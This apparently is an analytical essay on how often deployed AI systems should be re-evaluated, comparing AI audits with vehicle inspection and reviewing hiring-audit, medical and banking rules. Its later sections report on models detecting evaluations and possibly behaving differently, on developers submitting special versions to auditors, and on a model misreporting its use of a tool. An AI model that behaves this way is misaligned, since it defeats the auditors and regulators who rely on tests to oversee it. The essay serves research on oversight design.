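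The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way to reduce this problem for medical AI. A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the tests each must pass, and the risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can release those changes without further FDA review if they pass the tests. For example, it could retrain a model on scans from a new type of machine.

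*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes much more government involvement for the most capable general-purpose models, based on US aircraft certification. A regulator would have to authorise a model's training and approve its release, and would set safety measures for the developer to continue after release.

### Rules that require monitoring

The EU AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Each provider must write a monitoring plan, but the Act doesn't specify how often providers must measure performance. One provider could check hourly and another quarterly, so the monitoring isn't necessarily continuous. The requirement does at least cover drift that the rule on modifications leaves out.

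M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, gives US federal agencies monitoring duties of their own. Rules for buying military software are less clear. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed a hypothetical AI project through the Defense Department's main process for buying software. They found little or no direction on when to retrain a model or how to manage falling performance, though some supplementary guidance helped.

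Bank supervisors combined all three approaches long before the current AI laws. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) told banks to monitor their models, validate significant changes, and review every model at least once a year. The guidance covered any quantitative model, from simple credit scores to machine learning. Supervisors have since moved away from the fixed interval. The OCC told smaller banks in October 2025 that it did not require them to validate models every year, and in April 2026 the federal regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a less prescriptive version. The new version leaves out generative AI because the regulators considered it too new and fast-changing.

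### How many employers posted an audit?

Among the rules written specifically for AI, Local Law 144 has been in force long enough for several groups to study it. In October and November 2023, a few months after it took effect, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits as a job applicant might. They searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes in total. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the tool. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

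The rate for employers in general may be even lower, because the researchers added to their list 14 employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot study. They sampled 391 of the 511 listed employers at random, so the sample should have included about 11 of those 14. Without them, only about 7 of the other 380 had posted an audit, or 2%. That figure could be too low, because the list consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, and some of the 11 might have been on it anyway. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a later and longer search, which also found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

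An employer without an audit hasn't necessarily broken the law, because the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said it did not apply to them.

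Other employers may not have used such a tool, or may never have heard of the law. Some may have posted the audit where the students couldn't find it. Researchers can count the employers that clearly comply, but not the ones that break the law, because nobody outside a company knows whether it needed an audit. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

Employers also have a reason to keep a bad audit private. The researchers calculated that not complying would cost at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Auditors told another research team that some clients had paid for an audit and then refused to post it. One employer posted an audit with poor results for two groups but removed it before the Cornell study began.

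Some employers responded by no longer using the tools. One told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had done the same, even though the city was not enforcing the law. This could reduce discrimination if the tools were more biased than the people who replaced them, but the law doesn't require anyone to audit human recruiters for bias.

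### What did the audits measure?

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign, but not proof, of discrimination.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum score, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool that scores 0.3 as long as the employer posts the result, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The law instead relies on applicants to read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools. The Cornell students, who had training and knew what to look for, often couldn't find an audit in half an hour.

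All but 9 of the 386 ratios in the Cornell study looked good, at 0.8 or above. But auditors who spoke to the other research team thought many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fall below 0.8 for some group. Selective posting could explain the difference.

Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports covering 116 audits up to November 2024, and found that 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the Cornell study's 9 in 386, which counts individual ratios rather than audits. Those ratios came from 13 different reports with about 30 each, so the nine low ones could have been spread over most of the reports. Some low ratios will also be due to chance, because auditors may report results for groups that make up as little as 2% of the data.

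Missing data makes the ratios less reliable. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose that *n* people in a group applied and the tool selected *s* of them, while *x* other applicants didn't state their group. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between

*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

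In the earlier example, adding 50 applicants of unknown sex would put the women's rate anywhere from 27% to 60%. With the men's rate held at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the audits that gave enough information, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The 70% figure is an extreme case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

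Some audits did not measure the tool. The law lets auditors use invented "test data" when they don't have enough data on real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one of these, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Auditors can also pool data from many employers that use the same tool, so an employer's audit may include data on few or none of its own applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

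Gerchick and colleagues also checked whether employers repeated their audits. They found 2024 follow-ups for 13 of 25 reports from 2023, which they took as a sign of mixed compliance. The true compliance rate may be higher, because any audit from December 2023 was not yet due for renewal when the search ended in early November 2024, and some employers may have stopped using the audited tool.

The content of the repeat audits is more worrying. Some appeared to use data from the same period as the previous audit, so they couldn't show whether the tool had changed since. Others used newer data but did not give version numbers. If a ratio fell from 0.9 to 0.7, a reader could not tell whether the vendor had changed the model or different people had applied. Employers also often replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so anyone who had not saved the old report could not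 compare them.

### What did the city's enforcement achieve?

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 (dates from DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

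The department had looked at 32 companies and found one possible violation. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). If all 17 were real, the department caught about 6% of them. Some may not have been, because the state's auditors, like the Cornell students, had difficulty telling who needed an audit. The department struggled most when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

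Even perfect enforcement would only have ensured that employers posted audits and notices. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. Neither that study nor the one by Gerchick and colleagues measured discrimination before and after the law. The low number of audits is therefore evidence that the law was not working as intended, but it doesn't show how the law affected applicants.

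Researchers could measure that effect without the employers' help by sending matched applications under different names to employers in a city covered by such a law and in similar cities that are not, before and after the law takes effect. If the gap in replies narrowed only where the law applied, the law would be a likely reason. It is too late to collect the "before" data for New York City's Local Law 144, but researchers could still collect it in the next city or state that passes a similar law.

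Illinois's audits will be harder to evaluate. From January 2029, the state must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents that developers report. These incidents, which include deaths and injuries from a model escaping its developer's control, will probably be very rare. If there is one in the two years before the audits begin and none in the two years after, nobody will be able to tell whether the audits helped.

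### How often should anyone check?

The yearly interval in these laws does not appear to come from evidence about how quickly AI systems change. To learn what experts know about monitoring AI after release, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 people from government, industry and universities. The resulting paper, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists "What is the right cadence for monitoring?" among the questions that the field has not settled.

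Participants weren't sure whether checks should happen on set dates, after certain events, or both. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The review also doesn't settle who should monitor systems and who should fix the problems found. Several participants wanted outside evaluators to test systems repeatedly, but said that such evaluations are often done only once.

The review explains why checking more often may not be enough. Correct answers can be late, expensive or unavailable, so a monthly test may have nothing reliable to compare a model's output with. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, which would make every scheduled test catch fewer problems. Staff time and computing costs limit how much monitoring companies will do voluntarily.

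Rao and colleagues recorded what people said and wrote, but did not test any schedule. Their literature search ended in June 2025, so newer work may have answered some of the questions. The question of when to stop re-evaluating a model, which they take from earlier research, has no counterpart in the yearly laws. Car inspections end when the owner scraps the car. A developer can withdraw a served model but can't recall one that people have downloaded, and someone may still be using it years after the developer has stopped testing it.

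## Which lessons from vehicle inspection carry over to AI?

A sceptic could apply the vehicle evidence to AI with a short argument:

1. Periodic inspection of cars has little measurable effect on crashes.
2. Re-evaluating AI models at fixed intervals resembles inspecting cars in the ways that matter.
3. So re-evaluation at fixed intervals will have little measurable effect on the harm that AI causes.

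Chen and Das draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison because they assume that inspection works for cars. If the comparison is sound, it is evidence against their proposal.

The first premise is mostly right, although a small benefit can still be worth paying for if inspections are cheap. The second premise is much less certain. Car inspections probably achieve little because defects cause only about 3% of crashes, inspectors miss about half of the defects, and owners would fix many of the rest anyway. The sceptic's argument applies to AI only if something similar limits the benefit of inspecting AI systems, such as faults causing little of the harm, inspectors missing many faults, or developers fixing many of them anyway.

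### New faults and old ones

Car inspectors mostly look for wear, but much of the harm from AI doesn't come from degradation. A model may have had a flaw since its release, or it may work as intended while someone uses it to write scam emails. Most car crashes likewise have causes other than a defect, so the comparison supports scepticism about re-inspection. Nobody seems to have estimated what share of AI harm comes from degradation.

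However, a retest can also find flaws that the last test missed. Methods for testing AI are still improving, so a model that hasn't changed can pass one inspection and fail the next. This differs from vehicle inspection, where brake tests change little from year to year and a brake that hasn't worn since it passed will pass again.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated audit that OpenAI developed later, which would have found this behaviour before release. This is only one fairly common fault, so it doesn't show that the audit would find rarer ones.

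A sceptic could reply that the benefit comes from using a better test, not from retesting every year. A regulator could require a retest whenever a better test appears. If a yearly rule let the auditor reuse last year's test, the audit would miss the same flaw again, much as American inspection criteria from 1979 missed newer car equipment.

An AI system can change much more suddenly than a tyre wears out, so inspection at fixed intervals suits AI less well than cars. The difference is smaller for clinical models, which often drift slowly enough for a yearly test to be useful.

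A deployed system's behaviour can vary a lot even without a new model. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the typical rate varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next, although the largest changes were bigger between models. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during this time, so the models themselves may not explain the variation. But users experience the change whatever its cause, and a test at release won't detect it.

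### Preparing for the test

A predictable test gives the tested party time to prepare, and AI developers can prepare more easily than car owners. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) gives an example from April 2025, when Meta submitted an "experimental" version of its model Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena, a public leaderboard. That version briefly ranked second, but Meta released a different version to the public. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted the leaderboard's policy as LMArena expected, and revised the policy.

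If an AI developer chooses which version an auditor tests, it could submit a different version from the one it deploys. Developers can do this with leaderboards, although those aren't safety inspections. A car owner would have to bring a different car to the inspection to do the same.

Preparing for an inspection can help. Large American trucking firms followed the rules better for weeks around announced inspection campaigns. Similarly, users benefit if an AI developer fixes a real fault because an audit is due. But the developer might instead prepare a special version for the auditor, which wouldn't help users. An auditor could guard against this by testing the model through an ordinary customer account.

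Auditors may also be lenient if the company they audit chooses and pays them, as with garages in California and pollution auditors in Gujarat. Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their auditors. At workshops described by Rao and colleagues, one participant asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance checks when there are so many compliance failures.

Outsiders can check some of an AI auditor's work, which is harder with cars because a stranger can't inspect your brakes. Anyone with an account can query a served model, as Facchini did, so a lenient auditor risks being publicly contradicted. Outsiders can't check models that a company uses only internally, or repeat tests that need special access.

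### Do the tests measure what matters?

Volkswagen's diesel cars show that a product can pass its tests and still be faulty. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

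Inspecting the cars more often would not have helped, because they met the standards in testing stations as well as in the laboratory.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, their work led regulators to investigate, and Volkswagen then admitted what it had done. In September 2015, a week after its first formal notice to the company, the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for such software.

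Language models can often tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every type of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on a similar question, using a different collection of records. Their AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

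Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test, not whether they behave differently during it. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that some models can do both. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, but Ferrara argues that a model can acquire something equivalent in training without anyone intending it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess how well aligned a leading model was, because the model had so often stated that it was being tested. Requiring annual audits by law therefore doesn't guarantee that auditors will be able to reach a conclusion.

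Unrealistic tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a simulation because its actions have no real consequences. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a study of Google's Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell almost to zero when researchers made the setting more realistic and nudged the agents less. Repeating an unrealistic test could therefore lead a company to spend money on faults that rarely occur in use.

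None of this matters much for simpler systems, such as a model that turns blood-test results into a risk estimate. The model will process a patient's record the same way whether an auditor or a doctor submits it, so testing it is fairly similar to testing a car's brakes.

A test can also measure the wrong thing even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues checked whether OpenAI's tests had predicted how misbehaviour would change from one model to the next, looking at kinds of misbehaviour whose rate in real use had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Tests built from prompts that had previously caused problems predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance.

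A newer method, deployment simulation, was right 92% of the time. Researchers take real conversations from recent use, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. The percentages for the two methods could come from as few as 13 comparisons, with 7 correct predictions for the old tests and 12 for the new method, so the true difference could be smaller. For GPT-5.4, the new method was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change, and it underestimated the rate of the calculator fault by a factor of 21.

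After release, a provider can examine a sample of real conversations instead of running a simulation, which is the nearest equivalent to measuring emissions on the road. This creates privacy problems, and outside auditors usually don't have the data. Williams and colleagues found that a public collection of older conversations could partly replace that data. Simulations based on the collection correctly predicted, about 64% of the time, which of two models would misbehave less.

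### One test for every copy

Inspections in Texas cost owners about $16 per car because a mechanic had to examine each one, but a single AI test can cover every copy of a model. If a re-evaluation cost $1 million (an invented figure) and the model had 100 million users, the cost would be one cent per user, so the re-evaluation could be worthwhile even if it prevented far less than 1% of the model's harm.

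The cost per user is this low only when a model is widely used and its faults are the same everywhere. A hospital may need to test a model on its own patients, and an employer may need to test a hiring tool on its own applicants. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops also said that testing AI agents on long tasks is expensive and that qualified staff are hard to hire.

Faults in AI systems spread as easily as tests do. A worn brake endangers one car and the people near it, while a bad update can reach every user within days, so finding a fault early is worth more in AI than in cars. With millions of users, someone might notice the fault without an inspection, as Claude's users did in 2025 and 2026, but not when the harm is spread so thinly that no individual can see it, a problem that Rao and colleagues found in earlier research on incident reporting.

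AI systems can also be quicker to repair than cars. OpenAI began restoring the old version of GPT-4o four days after it started releasing the sycophantic update. Regulators approved the first modifications to Volkswagen's cars in January 2017, sixteen months after the EPA's first notice, and were still approving others in 2018. But a developer can't repair copies of a model that people have downloaded, and some of those people may not want the repair.

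### How often would the tests need to be?

The earlier formula for how much perfect inspections reduce the time systems spend defective also works for AI. Here *k* is the yearly rate at which new faults arise plus the yearly rate at which people fix them without a test prompting them to. Nobody seems to have measured these rates for AI, so the figures in this example are invented.

Suppose a served model develops a fault about once every two and a half years, or 0.4 times a year. If the fault is obvious, users complain and the provider fixes it within a month on average, a rate of 12 per year, so *k* = 12.4. If the fault is a bias that individual users can't see, it might last ten years on average without a test, a rate of 0.1 per year, so *k* = 0.5.

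| Type of fault | *k* per year | Faulty time removed by an annual test | Faulty time removed by a weekly test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 12.4 | 8% | 89% |
| Invisible to individual users | 0.5 | 79% | More than 99% |

An annual test of an AI system helps much less with conspicuous faults than with hidden ones. The same is true of cars, since a driver can hear grinding brakes without an inspection but may not notice a dead brake light. The main difference is that an automated test of a model can easily run every week, while nobody would inspect a car that often.

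The 79% depends on two generous assumptions, the first of which is perfect detection. If each annual test had only a 50% chance of finding the bias, the figure would fall to 56%. Even the 56% figure assumes that each test has an independent chance of finding the bias. A second mechanic may notice what the first one missed, but an automated test that doesn't measure a particular bias will miss it every time.

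The other assumption is that the model stays in use for many years. Of the four models in Facchini's first audit, three became unavailable by the route Facchini had used between about 9 and 18 months after their release. The fourth, GPT-4.1, will have lasted 21 months if OpenAI shuts it down in January 2027 as planned. If each model were tested every year after its release, three of the four would be tested only once, and DeepSeek-V3.1 would never be tested. If a model starts without the bias and its provider retires it after 18 months, one perfect test after a year removes 39% of the faulty time instead of 79%. The true figure may be closer to 79% if each new model inherits the old one's bias, as Facchini's results suggest can happen.

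### Rare harms that could be very large

Car crashes usually affect only a few people and happen often enough for researchers to count. Some AI harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, could be far larger and may not have happened yet. For these harms, the lack of a measurable effect is a poor guide to whether a test is worthwhile.

For example, suppose a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 would kill a million people, and re-evaluation reduces this chance by 1%. Re-evaluation would save ten lives a year on average, but no study could detect the effect.

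The objection is that similar arithmetic could justify almost any precaution. Anyone relying on it still needs a reason to think the test reduces the risk at all, and tests are most likely to miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including one, and it would take about 30 million to raise the chance to 95%. Testers can improve these odds by concentrating on situations where they expect failures, but only if they guess those situations correctly.

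### Which checks would catch which faults?

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares ways to time outside assessments of AI developers, including fixed schedules, triggering events and unannounced random checks. It suggests combining them, for example by using periodic reviews as a baseline and adding more after important changes. The table shows why a single timing rule is unlikely to be enough, assuming that a well-timed test can detect the fault and that random checks happen once a year on average.

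| Fault | Annual check | Change-triggered check | Random check | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long fault after an announced update | 8% chance | Yes | 8% chance | Yes |
| Month-long fault after an unannounced change | 8% chance | No | 8% chance | Yes |
| Slow drift in a hospital's patients | Yes, up to a year late | No, because the model hasn't changed | Yes, sometimes more than a year late | Yes, once the outcomes are known |
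| Many small changes that add up | Yes | Not if each one is below the threshold | Yes | Yes, if compared with a fixed baseline |
| Special version prepared for the auditor | No | No | More likely | Yes, if it covers real use |
| Old flaw that needs a new test | If the auditor adopts the new test | If the new test counts as a trigger | If the auditor adopts the new test | If the operator adds the new test |

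Checks triggered by change have wide support. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop about estimating AI risks. Participants could not agree how often to update their estimates, but they generally agreed that important new evidence should trigger an update and that a fixed schedule alone was not enough. A fixed schedule can be too slow when things change quickly and can waste effort when nothing has changed.

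Someone has to decide which changes to a system trigger a new check. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that under the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, this is largely up to the provider, which could describe every small change as unimportant. For example, if only an improvement of at least 10% in some dangerous capability triggers a check, five successive improvements of 5% would compound to about 28% without triggering one.

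*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's plan for tying testing partly to "meaningful new capabilities", because by the time the developer notices a jump in capability, the jump may already be too large for its safeguards. The review recommends frequent tests at regular intervals instead. Some triggers, such as an accident, prompt testing only after harm has occurred.

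Random checks are harder to prepare for, but they leave some longer gaps. Perfect checks at random times, averaging *r* per year, remove *r*/(*k* + *r*) of the faulty time. For the hidden bias in the example, an average of one random check a year removes 67%, compared with 79% for a fixed annual check. Random checks work better if preparation reduces the fixed check's detection rate below about 69%. A regulator could avoid the longest gaps by choosing a secret date within each year.

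Continuous monitoring would catch the most faults, but only in the things it measures. It can also produce many false alarms. If a company tracks 20 measures every week, and each has a 5% chance of looking abnormal by luck, it will get one false alarm a week on average. Staff may start to ignore the alarms, or raise the alarm threshold until the system misses real faults.

### A trial that could settle the question

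A randomised trial could test the sceptic's conclusion without relying on the comparison with cars. Researchers would have to randomise organisations or models, not users, because one fault can reach everyone who uses a model. A hundred million users of the same model therefore provide only one independent observation of whether that fault occurred.

There are too few leading AI developers for such a trial, but there are many hospitals. Suppose that 800 hospitals run their own models for predicting sepsis. Researchers could assign 200 at random to each of four schedules:

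- a test on the same date every year
- a test on one unannounced date each year
- a test every month
- no scheduled tests.

All four groups would still test their models after a significant change, just as all the cars in Norway's trial were subject to roadside checks, so the new trial would measure what scheduled tests add. Comparing the two yearly schedules would show whether advance notice matters, which Norway's trial could not show. Hospitals that replaced their models would keep their schedules.

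The researchers would need to choose the outcomes before the trial began. The main one could be the share of hospitals whose model had a serious fault on a given day, such as risk estimates wrong by more than a stated amount. A second could be the number of patients harmed by late treatment for sepsis. Williams and colleagues set a partial precedent by freezing their predictions and measurement method before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, although they had updated the method after its release.

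A separate team should measure outcomes the same way at every hospital, without knowing the hospital's inspection schedule. If hospitals reported their own faults, the monthly group would appear to have more of them simply because it looked more often. The team would also need a rule for warning a hospital about a dangerous fault. These warnings would reduce how long faults last in all four groups and make the effects of the schedules look more alike, but withholding them would be hard to justify.

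With 200 hospitals per group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a large effect, such as if 20% of hospitals in one group and 10% in another had a serious fault on the chosen day.

An effect on harm would be harder to detect. If faults caused 3% of the harm and better testing prevented half of that, the trial would need about 70,000 harmed patients in each group for the same 80% chance of detecting the effect. If faults caused 30% of the harm, it would need only about 700. Both numbers would be higher in practice, because patients in the same hospital have similar risks. A pilot study should therefore start by estimating the share of harm that faults cause.

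If testing reduced both faults and harm, the sceptic would be wrong about these models. If it reduced faults but not harm, in a trial large enough to detect a drop in harm, the result would be much like Norway's for car inspections. If it reduced neither, either the tests would be missing the faults or nobody would be fixing them.

For served models, researchers could randomise the types of fault instead. A provider might list 300 unwanted behaviours and randomly assign each to weekly, quarterly or yearly tests. Two years later, researchers could use stored conversations to estimate how long each type of fault had lasted. Fixing one fault might also fix or cause another, so researchers would need to group related behaviours.

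The individual tests could be quite sensitive. Facchini calculates that two runs of 5,400 calls each have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.10 standard deviations in the advantage for founders from elite universities, if every response is treated as independent. The advantage GPT-4.1 gave these founders changed by about that much in a year.

Neither trial could show whether re-evaluation prevents catastrophes, because too few would occur to measure a difference. Researchers could instead plant severe faults in copies of a model that nobody outside the trial can use, then measure what share of them the auditors find. However, auditors might find planted faults more easily than natural ones.
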